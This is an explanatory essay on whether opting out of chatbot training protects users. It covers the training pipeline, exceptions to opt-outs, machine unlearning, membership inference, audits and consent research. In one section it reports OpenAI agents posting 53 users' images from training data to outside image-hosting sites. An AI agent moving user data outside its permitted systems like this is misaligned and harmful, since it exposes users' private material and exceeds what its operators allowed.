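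3. The provider selects conversations for training. This is where the switch acts. If it is off, the provider should leave out the person's new conversations unless an exception applies.
4. Software removes account details and looks for personal information in the text.
5. Contractors may read some of the conversations and rate the answers.
6. The provider builds a training set. It may include whole conversations as text for the model to predict, keep only the questions and have another model answer them, or turn a conversation into a practice task.
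7. In a training run, a program uses the training set to adjust the model's parameters.
8. The provider releases the finished model, and may use its answers to train other models.

In the fourth step, OpenAI removes account details and then uses a version of its Privacy Filter to strip out names, contact details and account numbers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. No such filter can remove everything that identifies a person. If the only vet on a small island asks for advice about a dispute with a neighbour, for example, other islanders could recognise the vet even with the name removed.

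OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors for the fifth step, according to leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026). They read real prompts, including whole conversations, and criticise ChatGPT's replies, for instance for flattering the user. They don't see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged to Cox that sensitive details can still get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Contractors may learn more about a user from summaries of their ChatGPT memories, even without the username, according to *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

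The seventh step explains why a late refusal has so little effect. A training run works through the data in batches, and after each batch the program updates the model roughly like this:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × average gradient of the batch

A training batch can hold millions of words, so one chat usually shifts the model's parameters very little. The next batch starts from the shifted parameters, which mixes the chat's effect with the effects of everything that follows. The finished model has no separate entry for that chat that an engineer could look up and delete.

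### How OpenAI's agents came to hold 53 users' images

Training data can also leak before it reaches a released model. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on computers, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. The links were not publicly listed.

Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI's agents sent images that users had put into ChatGPT to outside websites. The users had not opted out, so OpenAI could use the images for training. It had removed the account details and copied the images into the internal training and testing systems where the agents worked, so the agents didn't need to break into anyone's account.

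OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". It said that the leaks predated safeguards it added that summer, and that it had got most of the images taken down.

OpenAI declined to say whether the leaked images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company's filters might not remove all personal information.

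OpenAI also said it could not link the images back to user accounts. That gives users some protection from OpenAI's staff, but presumably also prevents the company from telling the people affected. Anyone who had opted out before uploading a picture should have been safe from this leak. Opting out reduces the number of copies that can leak, so even people who don't mind slightly influencing a future model have a reason to do it.

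### What providers can use despite an opt-out

Some companies' exceptions let them train on a new conversation even if the user has opted out, while others' let them keep an old copy.

| What happened | Rule |
|---|---|
| A ChatGPT user rates an answer | OpenAI may train on "the entire conversation associated with that feedback" |
| Anthropic flags a Claude chat, or the user reports it | Anthropic may still process content "flagged for safety review or explicitly reported via feedback mechanisms", in Wheeler's summary |
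| A programmer has allowed training on full environments in Codex | The ChatGPT switch and privacy portal "will not affect" that setting |
| A human reviewer has already received a Gemini chat | Google may keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
| OpenAI has already unlinked a chat from the account | OpenAI's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days does not apply |

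The rule on ratings probably surprises the most people. Someone might spend an hour asking ChatGPT about a divorce, then ask it in the same conversation to convert a recipe to grams and press thumbs-down because the answer is wrong. OpenAI may then train on the part about the divorce too. A company needs some of the text to make sense of a rating, but it could ask the user to confirm first, or use only the rated answer and the question before it.

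Users may not know that the safety exception applies to them. A novelist writing about a poisoning, or a nurse asking about overdoses, could trigger an automatic flag without breaking any rule. A company has good reason to keep some flagged material, because it can't improve its detection of abuse without examples, and people planning abuse would be the first to opt out. These reasons support using the chats to train safety systems much more than using them to make Claude better at writing or coding.

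De-identification can also limit the effect of a later opt-out or deletion. Removing the account details from a copy hides the person's identity from reviewers, but the provider may then be unable to find that copy when the person opts out or deletes the original.

### A user who opts out in month six

Suppose someone opens a free ChatGPT account on January 1 and opts out on June 15. Suppose also that OpenAI released a model in May trained on chats from January and February, and that by June 15 it had already selected spring chats for an August training run.

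| Conversation | Effect of opting out on June 15 |
|---|---|
| January chat about a job offer | None on the May model, which has already trained on it |
| April chat about an illness | None promised, because OpenAI's rule covers only new conversations |
| The same April chat, continued on July 1 | Unclear, because the new messages belong to an old conversation |
| New chat on July 2 | OpenAI should not train on it |
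| New chat on July 3 with a thumbs-up | OpenAI may train on all of it |

The user could delete the April chat when opting out. That would help if OpenAI had not yet made a de-identified copy, but the user cannot check whether it had. Starting a new conversation in July instead of continuing the old one would avoid the uncertainty in the third row.

Anthropic makes a clearer promise, to leave deleted chats out of future training, but the user still has to know which ones to delete.

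Andreas Thom, a mathematician at the Technical University of Dresden, was in a similar position, having reportedly opted out on June 29, 2026. OpenAI later announced that its Astra model had built the first known non-sofic group, an algebraic object that mathematicians had long looked for. Thom had discussed related ideas with ChatGPT in private, and he accused OpenAI of misleading him about whether it had trained on those sessions. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts, according to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest*. Under OpenAI's published rule, his opt-out would have protected only what he wrote from the end of June onwards.

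### Can a model unlearn a conversation?

A provider can remove a chat's influence completely by deleting every copy from the training set and retraining the model from scratch. Doing this for a large model every time someone opts out would cost far too much. Atlassian's promise to retrain is more practical, because one scheduled retraining can cover many customers.

Researchers who work on machine unlearning look for methods that take less computation than full retraining. They usually want a model that behaves as though it had never trained on the deleted data. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed dividing the data into separate parts, training a small model on each and combining their answers. If a provider divides its data into 20 parts, deleting one chat means retraining one small model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining them all.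 But each small model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which tends to make it weaker, and providers build their assistants around large models trained on all the data together.

Other methods train the finished model a little more to push it away from the unwanted text. *MUSE* (Shi et al., 2024) tested eight of these on seven-billion-parameter models, using news articles and the Harry Potter books as the material to forget. Most methods reduced how much of the text the models repeated. However, all but one either left strong signs that the models had trained on the text or pushed them so unnaturally far from it that an attacker could still tell. The methods also often made the models worse at other tasks and coped badly with repeated deletion requests, which a provider with millions of users would receive constantly.

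Some of the "forgotten" material was also still in the models. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) took models that had been given extra training to forget specific material and stored them at lower numerical precision, as companies commonly do to make models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve general ability, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before this step and could produce 83% afterwards. The extra training had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding them undid much of the change.

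These experiments used texts that the researchers could identify. To make a model unlearn someone's chats, a provider would first have to find them, which is difficult if the copies have been de-identified.

A provider can instead limit in advance how much a model learns from any one text. Differential privacy does this by capping each text's effect on the parameters and adding random noise during training. It comes with a mathematical guarantee, which says that for any possible result:

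probability with the text ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model trained this way with ε = 2. Apart from δ, including a passage in the training data could therefore make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely. Google found that VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The guarantee covers each passage of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words), so it is weaker for someone who has written hundreds of chats.

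### The switch that users found back on

In September 2026 many people checked whether their ChatGPT opt-out was still in place. On September 9 the developer Edoardo Contente argued in a widely shared thread that OpenAI's two controls, the app's switch and the privacy portal, made it seem that using one might not be enough. OpenAI's Thomas Sottiaux called this "flatly false". He described the controls as independent ways to opt out, and according to OpenAI's documentation, either is also sufficient.

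In a "Tell HN" thread on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, a user made the more serious complaint that OpenAI kept turning the training setting back on. The user had switched it off, carefully noted when, and later found it on again. The AI Downside quotes another user who had turned it off the previous week and "checked this morning and voila, it was on". A third found it on after resubscribing and updating the app. Other users, notably in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years.

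An OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that the company takes great care over privacy and does more than the law requires, but did not explain the reports. The AI Downside found no evidence that OpenAI had done this deliberately. A fault affecting some accounts after an update or a change of plan would fit the mixed reports, and so would some people misremembering their choice.

OpenAI could settle most of this because a privacy setting, unlike a de-identified chat, belongs to a particular account. The company could check its records for changes that no user had made and publish the number. It could also show each user a dated history of the setting. Until then, people who worry about the switch can also opt out through the portal. If the two controls are as independent as Sottiaux said, that opt-out should hold even when the app's switch changes.

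The effects of a fault could be permanent. If the switch turned on by itself in July and the user noticed in September, turning it off again would cover new conversations, but two months of chats might already be in a training set.

### Can a company trace its own training data?

A dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, suggests that OpenAI itself can't always say whose data influenced a model. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works for Anthropic, spent almost a year on problems about fluid motion, using both Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They had a breakthrough on August 15, 2026. On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. By September 5 its agents had resolved Navier–Stokes.

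Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions, which contained all their drafts. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and "did not get an answer", according to the statement Willison (2026) quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. Buckmaster added that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

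OpenAI answered publicly that its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before its release, and had not accessed any particular user's data to solve the problem. But it said it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it considered this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported the same admission. A day later OpenAI gave the New York Times a more strongly worded statement, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*.

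Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, also said, "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models." That rules out someone pasting the pair's work into a request, but not the use of that work in an earlier training run.

The dates make some kinds of influence less likely. OpenAI started its own effort 17 days after the pair's breakthrough, which left little time to collect a conversation, filter it and train a large model on it. Drafts from the previous winter or spring could much more easily have gone through that process. The mathematical evidence is also mixed. OpenAI proved a different result about the Euler equations, a simpler model of fluids, and Bubeck said its method there was totally different. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's solution to the full Navier–Stokes problem used a method similar to the pair's.

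It is hard to see how anyone could measure what the drafts contributed, which might be nothing. OpenAI could at least search its training sets for distinctive passages from the drafts, without needing to know who wrote them. A match would show that the model had trained on the text, but not that the text had helped with the proof.

#### The Copenhagen researchers and Claude

A similar question arose about Anthropic the same month. The company announced that Claude, with "only high-level direction from our scientists", had discovered a new enzyme system with repeated DNA sequences like those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. A University of Copenhagen researcher then said that his team had been sharing its own research with Claude and that the new finding matched it, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s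 artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Hunt (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists had guided the search more than the company suggested.

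Anthropic replied that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them. The denial about training is surprisingly broad, because Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed it to train on chats since 2025 unless users opt out. The terms and the denial can both be accurate, since Anthropic can have permission to train on chats without doing so. Anthropic could make its denial easier to assess by specifying which model it used and whether the statement covers all users' chats or only certain accounts.

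The similar findings are weak evidence of copying, because two groups that search the same kinds of genetic data can find the same system independently, as often happens in science. Evidence of copying would be much stronger if Claude had reproduced the Copenhagen team's unpublished wording, a label the team invented or an error in the team's notes.

### What outsiders can test

Researchers have tried to detect training data from a model's behaviour, a method called membership inference. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to predict text it has trained on better than similar text it hasn't. In the simplest test, a researcher measures how well the model predicts a passage and infers that the model trained on it if the score passes a set threshold. But models also predict clichés and standard computer code well, so stronger tests compare the result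 with those of other models, some trained with the passage and some without.

In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) tried several tests for whether a text was in a model's training data. They used models with up to 12 billion parameters and public training data. In most settings the tests did barely better than guessing. Most training texts had been used only about once, among a huge number of others, and many texts outside the training data overlapped with texts in it.

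Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained many comparison models, with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, their AUC was still below 0.7. AUC is the chance that a test scores a random text from the training data higher than a random text from outside it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

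A test that scores 0.7 is far too inaccurate to justify accusing a company. Suppose the test's results for texts inside and outside the training data follow bell curves of equal width, and a researcher sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only 1% of the texts outside. It would then catch only about 6% of the texts the model did train on. If a provider had secretly trained on 100 of 1,000 opted-out chats, the test would correctly flag about 6 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 900, so most of the flagged chats would not have been used for training.

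Ordinary users are in a worse position than these researchers. They can't train comparison models on OpenAI's data, and chat apps normally show answers without the probabilities. If the provider used their chats only to write practice tasks, the model may never have been trained to predict their words.

#### Planted markers

A user who plans ahead can run a fairer test by making up 1,000 random phrases, choosing one by lottery and using it in chats after opting out. When the provider releases a new model, the user can compare the probabilities it assigns to all 1,000 phrases. If the model never trained on the chosen phrase, that phrase has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being ranked most likely. Jie Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, recommend random markers because their false alarm rate is known, unlike that of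 ordinary membership inference. They also accept evidence that a model can reproduce long passages of the text word for word.

Getting a model to remember the phrase is difficult. Meeus and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length passages that appeared 100 times. They had some success with longer ones that appeared 1,000 times, but the AUC was only 0.75. Few people would repeat the same paragraph 1,000 times in their chats, and software that removes duplicates might delete most of the copies. OpenAI's filter could also remove a marker that looked like an account number.

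A positive result could therefore be strong evidence that a provider had ignored an opt-out, while a negative one would show very little. Researchers could learn more from a negative result by planting different markers in two groups of accounts, one that allows training and one that has opted out. If tests of a later model detected markers only from the first group, that would be real evidence that the provider honoured opt-outs. A consumer organisation with several hundred volunteers could try this, though it might wait a year for the next model and still find no markers from either group.

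### Audits and inspections

An auditor with access to a company's systems could get a much clearer answer. They could open test accounts, opt out, and look for those accounts' chats in the training data. They could also compare the list of conversations selected for training with each user's setting at the time, including users who had rated an answer or triggered a safety flag. The comparison would have to happen before the company removed the account details, because afterwards the auditor couldn't tell whose chat was whose.

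Many technology companies pay for independent security audits. In a common type, SOC 2, an accounting firm checks whether a company follows the controls it has described. Those controls might cover only passwords, staff access and backups, so a clean report doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tested the training opt-out. A more useful report would state how many opted-out conversations the auditor looked for in training sets and how many it found. Some business customers have a contractual right to audit their provider, but the consumer terms give individuals no comparable right.

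Willison's experience shows how little a careful user can learn by asking. He wanted to know whether a secret key in a Codex session could later appear in someone else's answer. Someone at OpenAI assured him that the company takes great pains to prevent this but would not describe how. OpenAI has a plausible reason to keep some details private, since a full description of a filter might help people evade it, but that reason doesn't apply to publishing the filter's error rate.

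Under EU data protection law, national authorities can audit a company, order it to provide information, and get access to its premises and equipment. An authority could inspect the code that reads the opt-out switch, which no user could do. It would need engineers who understand the training process. The inspection would normally show only how the system worked at the time, and each new product or training run could introduce a new error.

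People in the EU also have a right to ask for a copy of their personal data. A company may refuse if it can show that it cannot identify which data is theirs, unless they provide information that lets it do so. To find a de-identified chat, the company might need a distinctive passage to search for, so people who keep copies of their conversations have a better chance of getting an answer.

### Designs that keep the provider out

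Users don't have to rely on an opt-out if the provider never receives a readable copy of their conversations. The simplest way to ensure this is to run a downloaded model on one's own computer. However, the best models are usually too large for a home computer, and the companies behind several of them don't let people download them. Amazon's abandoned Echo setting did a small part of the processing at home.

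Some companies have built servers that are meant to process a request without letting even their own staff read it. Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024:

1. Apple publishes a record of the software it runs on these servers, so that outside researchers can inspect it.
2. Before sending a request, the user's device asks the server for cryptographic proof of what software it is running.
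3. The device compares this with the public record. If they match, it encrypts the request so that only that server can read it.
4. The server answers and deletes the request.

This is better evidence than a promise in a privacy policy, because Apple would have to change the software to start saving requests for training, and researchers would have a chance to notice. Meta announced a similar design for AI features in WhatsApp in 2025, and Google announced one for some of its AI features later that year.

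Under zero data retention, the provider can read a request while answering it, and the customer has to trust the provider not to keep it.

Users of sealed servers must still trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from widely used secure server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker had to attach the equipment to the server, which is difficult for an outsider but much easier for the company that runs the data centre.

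Such a design also prevents providers from training on the conversations or having contractors review them, and makes it harder to search them for signs of abuse. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is meant to ease this last problem for business customers. For an individual's ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI still relies on the opt-out switch.

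## Do people who leave training switched on consent to it?

Some do. A ChatGPT user who knows about the training setting, understands roughly what it does and keeps it on to help improve the models has consented to training. But OpenAI sees the same setting on the account of someone who has never heard of it. In surveys of British chatbot users, most did not know they could opt out, so an unchanged setting is poor evidence of consent.

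### What consent requires

People can consent by staying silent, but only under certain conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who tells a company's board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks, so everyone has agreed. Simmons argued that silence counts as consent here partly because the members know the chairman is asking for their agreement, so a member who slept through the question would not have consented. The members also have a clear opportunity to object, can do so easily and would not suffer badly for it.

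*A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, is mainly about medicine and research. It distinguishes consent that satisfies an institution's rules from consent in the fuller sense of authorising something, which requires acting intentionally, with substantial understanding and free of other people's control. A patient who signs a hospital's consent form without understanding it has consented only in the first sense. Someone who clicks "Accept" on a provider's terms may similarly enter a contract without authorising much of what is in it.

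For AI training, these ideas suggest four conditions:

1. The person knows that the provider will train on their data unless they refuse.
2. They understand roughly what this involves.
3. They can refuse without undue cost.
4. They do something that expresses agreement. On Simmons' account, silence can be enough if the person knows it will count as a yes.

EU data protection law is stricter about the fourth condition. Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and people must give it through a statement or a clear affirmative action, as the law firm HSF Kramer explained in *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019).

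The EU's highest court applied this standard in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49 ran an online lottery and had shown entrants a pre-ticked box to accept advertising cookies. The court ruled that leaving the tick in place was not consent, because nobody could tell whether an entrant had agreed or had ignored the box. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as consent to the cookies either. The company also had to tell people how long the cookies would last and whether third parties could access them.

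By this standard, a training switch that the provider turned on and the user never touched does not show consent. Providers can reply that the law often doesn't require consent. In Europe, for example, they may be able to rely on legitimate interests instead. That may make the training lawful without users' agreement, but it doesn't show that they agreed.

### Do people know about training and the opt-out?

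Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and did not mention privacy in the invitation. About 76% had heard that companies might train on users' chats, but only 29% knew that they could opt out. Fifteen people (7%) had opted out, about a quarter of those who knew they could.

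*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) found even less awareness among 906 people in the UK who used chatbots every week. In mid-2024, 36% knew their data could be used to improve a model, and 14% knew they could opt out. Another 77% weren't sure whether they could.

Differences in the questions may explain part of the gap between the surveys. Malki and colleagues explained model training at the start and then asked whether people had heard of companies doing it. Someone with a vague idea that apps learn from their users could say yes without realising that this applies to their own chats. Over 70% of the respondents in that survey had completed higher education, so the figures may also be too high for users in general.

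A company can argue that it has respected people's choice if it tells them clearly and gives them an easy way to refuse. A court in Cologne accepted much of this argument in a case about Meta's plan to train on Europeans' posts. According to the law firm Freshfields (2025), the court found that an average user could easily object and that six weeks from the notification was enough time to decide.

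The argument is sound for people who noticed the notification. *Only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), published by the Austrian privacy group noyb, reports a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that noyb commissioned from the polling company Gallup. Of those surveyed, 27% had not heard of Meta's plan. Only 40% of Instagram users remembered the notification in the app, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. Among people aged 16 to 30, 21% remembered Meta informing them, compared with 48% of those over 60.

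noyb was considering a class action against Meta when it published the survey, so it had an interest in low figures. Some people will also have read the notification, decided they didn't mind and forgotten about it. But Meta's plan was in the news for a year. A smaller company that changes its terms can't count on journalists to tell the people who miss its email.

### Do they understand what they are allowing?

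Malki and colleagues showed people a mock-up of a chatbot's settings and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. 54% gave the correct answer, that the company would stop training on their data but the model would keep the patterns it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would lose those patterns too, and 10% thought the company would continue training on their data.

The mistake the 36% made matters for consent because people who believe they can withdraw everything later have little reason to worry about leaving the setting on now.

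Others don't know what training is. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support. One participant was unsure whether their information "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". Someone willing to agree to the first could still object strongly to the second.

Each participant in that survey rated four of nine privacy controls, such as deleting a conversation or opting out of training. People felt less protected by the training opt-out than by any other control. Many had not thought about training until they read the description, and then doubted that a switch could prevent it. A provider that explains training clearly may therefore worry some users, which gives it a commercial reason to keep the explanation short and positive.

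*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) includes an example of how wording can affect a person's decision about training. Ten computer science students did tasks such as summarising documents and drafting emails on a copy of ChatGPT's interface. One noticed the training setting and said, "I would opt out of this," but decided to stay in after reading a description like the one in ChatGPT. The researchers point out that this description emphasised the benefits of sharing and did not mention any privacy risk.

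Tao and colleagues found that AI companies' privacy policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software and required college-level reading ability.

Even a well-informed user may want to allow training on some conversations but not others. They might gladly share questions about Python but not a conversation about their marriage. In interviews for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023), several ChatGPT users assumed that the opt-out applied to individual conversations, like a browser's private mode. ChatGPT's temporary chats now work somewhat like this, but users have to remember to open one before they start typing.

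Training also covers uses that nobody can describe in advance. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that people whose work AI companies collect from the web must choose between agreeing permanently to every future use of a model and missing out on uses they might welcome. Chat users face the same choice, because someone who allows training in 2026 can't know whether the resulting model will help doctors, write adverts or do that person's own job.

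#### Other people in the conversation

Users can consent only for themselves, but their chats contain a lot of information about other people. They paste in emails from colleagues, describe a parent's illness and upload photos of friends. However well a provider words its consent request to users, it doesn't get consent from these other people. One student in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues admitted to being more careful with their own contact details than with someone else's, "which is not good".

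Four of the six companies that King and colleagues examined appeared to train on children's chats. If adults often misunderstand the setting, a 13-year-old leaving it on is even weaker evidence of consent.

### Can they refuse without undue cost?

Silence is weak evidence of consent when refusing would have severe consequences. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), the philosopher David Hume considered the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who can reject the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

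Refusing AI training is rarely very hard, and it has become easier. In the 2023 interviews, some people let OpenAI train on their chats because they would otherwise have lost their chat history. ChatGPT users can now opt out with one switch and keep their history, and Claude users who opt out also have their data kept for a much shorter time. For people who know about these settings, the third condition is largely met. It isn't met for Gemini users who want to keep their saved chats, or for Instagram users in Australia who would have to make their accounts private to opt out.

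The effort also adds up for someone who uses a chatbot, a social network and an office program, each with its own settings. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints on social media, quotes one person who said a platform had made opting out "deliberately difficult" and another who kept finding their privacy settings changed back after updates. These complaints don't show how common the problems are, but they help explain why some people stop trying to opt out.

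About one in six of the people Kwesi and colleagues surveyed believed that no control could really protect them. One respondent compared chatbots to Facebook: "I can delete my Facebook account, but I can't make them delete their copy." People who think this way may leave training on because refusing seems pointless, which is different from agreeing to it.

### What a low opt-out rate shows

A provider might point out that hardly anyone opts out and conclude that most people are happy with training. But someone has to do three things before they appear in the figures:

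share who opt out = share who know they can × share of those who object × share of those who succeed

"Succeed" here covers everything between objecting and having the setting off, including remembering to do it, finding the right page and bothering to finish. In the survey by Malki and colleagues, 28.9% knew about the opt-out and 7.1% had used it. Very different levels of objection would produce that result:

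| Know they can opt out | Of those, object | Of those, succeed | Opt out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.9% | 26% | 95% | 7.1% |
| 28.9% | 50% | 49% | 7.1% |
| 28.9% | 70% | 35% | 7.1% |

In the survey by Grosse and Ebert, only 14% knew that they could opt out, so the opt-out rate could hardly have been higher than that even if every user had objected. Objection could be more or less common among the 71% who didn't know about the opt-out than among those who did, and we can't tell which from their behaviour.

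The first row of the table is realistic. Malki and colleagues also asked how worried people were about companies training on chats; 74% were not at all or only slightly concerned, and 26% were more concerned. If people who knew about the opt-out objected at about this rate, and nearly all of those who objected managed to opt out, the share opting out would be close to the 7% who had done so. This is the best evidence that most users don't mind training very much.

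But people can be unworried about a use of their data without agreeing to it. Someone may not worry about a stranger reading their shopping list and still say no if asked. In noyb's survey, only 7% of Meta users wanted the company to use their data for AI. The share of chatbot users who had opted out in the British survey also happened to be 7%, though such a low opt-out rate could suggest acceptance.

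noyb's figure has limits too. It concerns years of posts on social networks, which people wrote for friends, and many of the other 93% may simply not have cared. It can't tell us how many ChatGPT users would refuse if OpenAI asked them. Between the two surveys, there is room for anything from a modest minority to a large majority.

Many people who left training switched on didn't know the setting existed. Those who knew and didn't bother to turn it off often don't object strongly, but someone who objects mildly still hasn't consented.

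### How much the default changes the answer

Whether people appear to consent can depend on what happens if they do nothing. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people in an online survey whether the researchers could contact them about more health surveys. When people had to tick a box to be contacted, 48% agreed. When they had to tick a box to avoid contact, 96% were counted as agreeing. About half of the apparent agreement in the second group therefore depended on the default.

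Small changes in layout also affect whether people consent. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues showed 40 people different cookie notices as they browsed the web. Removing the "reject all" button from the first screen, which made refusing slower but still possible, increased the share who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Making the training setting more visible can lead more people to opt out. In the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues, ten students first worked with an ordinary copy of ChatGPT's interface, and none of them looked for the setting. In a second session, a panel with a shortcut to the setting appeared whenever they were about to send sensitive information. Eight noticed the privacy controls and four opted out of training, although the setting itself hadn't changed. We can't infer what most users would do from ten computer science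 students working with made-up documents.

Defaults are only part of the explanation. In the first of two experiments in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), most of the 228 participants accepted cookies whether or not the design pushed them towards it. After years of cookie notices, many people seem to click "agree" out of habit. The second experiment reversed the design to favour privacy, and preselecting the private option and making the other one harder to reach did change what people chose. An active click is better evidence of consent than silence, but people can also click just to close a window.

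The largest study of defaults in AI training, *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), examined 3.4 million websites in five European countries for machine-readable signals that refuse AI training. Some companies that host websites or online shops add such a signal by default, and between 60% and 95% of the sites using those companies' services had it. Where owners had to turn on the refusal themselves, at most 2.1% did. The two groups of customers may differ in other ways, so the default may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains most of it.

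Lawenda's results are a problem both for people who treat an unchanged default as consent and for people who treat it as refusal. A baker whose web host blocks AI crawlers hasn't really refused training, and a ChatGPT user who never changed the setting hasn't really accepted it. If OpenAI switched to opt-in and only 2% of users turned training on, that wouldn't prove that the other 98% objected.

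Opt-in protects consent better than opt-out, however, because opt-out treats silence as permission. A surgeon who asks whether a patient wants an optional operation and gets no answer doesn't operate, even though the patient might have said yes. Consent gives someone a permission they didn't have before, so that permission is missing when nobody knows what the other person wants.

### Anthropic's pop-up and a neutral question

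Anthropic's 2025 pop-up avoided one of the main problems with opt-outs, which is that users may not notice them. Existing users had to respond to it to keep using Claude, though they could do so without reading it.

The design of the window was much less fair. It had a large "Accept" button for the new terms and, below it in smaller print, a switch that allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions. The switch was on by default. Users had to make a choice, but they could do so by pressing "Accept" without touching the switch or even noticing it.

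A neutral version would have asked about training separately: "May we use your new chats to train our models and keep them for up to five years?" It would have had "Yes" and "No" buttons of the same size and colour, with neither selected in advance.

| User | Anthropic's pop-up | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Has read it and wants to share | Presses "Accept" | Presses "Yes" |
| Has read it and objects | Turns off the switch, then presses "Accept" | Presses "No" |
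| Wants the window to go away | Presses "Accept", which allows training | Presses either button |

The designs differ most for the third user. With Anthropic's pop-up, data from everyone in a hurry is used for training. With the neutral question, some of them would press "No", though habit might lead more of them to press "Yes". The neutral question also makes refusing no harder than agreeing, whereas Anthropic's pop-up required an extra step to refuse.

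Anthropic's pop-up looks much like the lottery page in the *Planet49* case. In both, the company preselected the answer it preferred, and people pressed a button that was mainly for something else. The ruling would apply only where a company relies on consent as its legal ground, but the court's reasoning is still useful here. Anthropic can't tell from the setting whether a user who pressed "Accept" agreed to training or just wanted to get back to work.

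Anthropic told users that they were always in control of the setting and could change it at any time. This helps someone who pressed "Accept" too quickly and realises it a week later, but not someone who never realises it.

A provider that believes its users agree could test this with little effort by showing a random half of its new users a window like Anthropic's and the other half the neutral question. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second allowed training, the window's design would account for 30 of every 90 people who seemed to agree. If the two figures were nearly the same, the provider would have good evidence that users' settings reflected what they wanted.

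### Would providers get enough data by asking?

Anthropic also argued that people who share their chats help produce "better models for all users". If so, people who opt out benefit from other people's data without contributing their own, which can seem unfair. But that benefit is a reason to consent, and doesn't show that people who leave training on have consented. Hospitals ask for consent before taking blood, even though blood donation also helps everyone.

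Providers also expect only some customers to contribute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business customers get the improved models without sharing their data by default. If that is acceptable for a bank, it is hard to see why it would be unfair for a student on a free plan.

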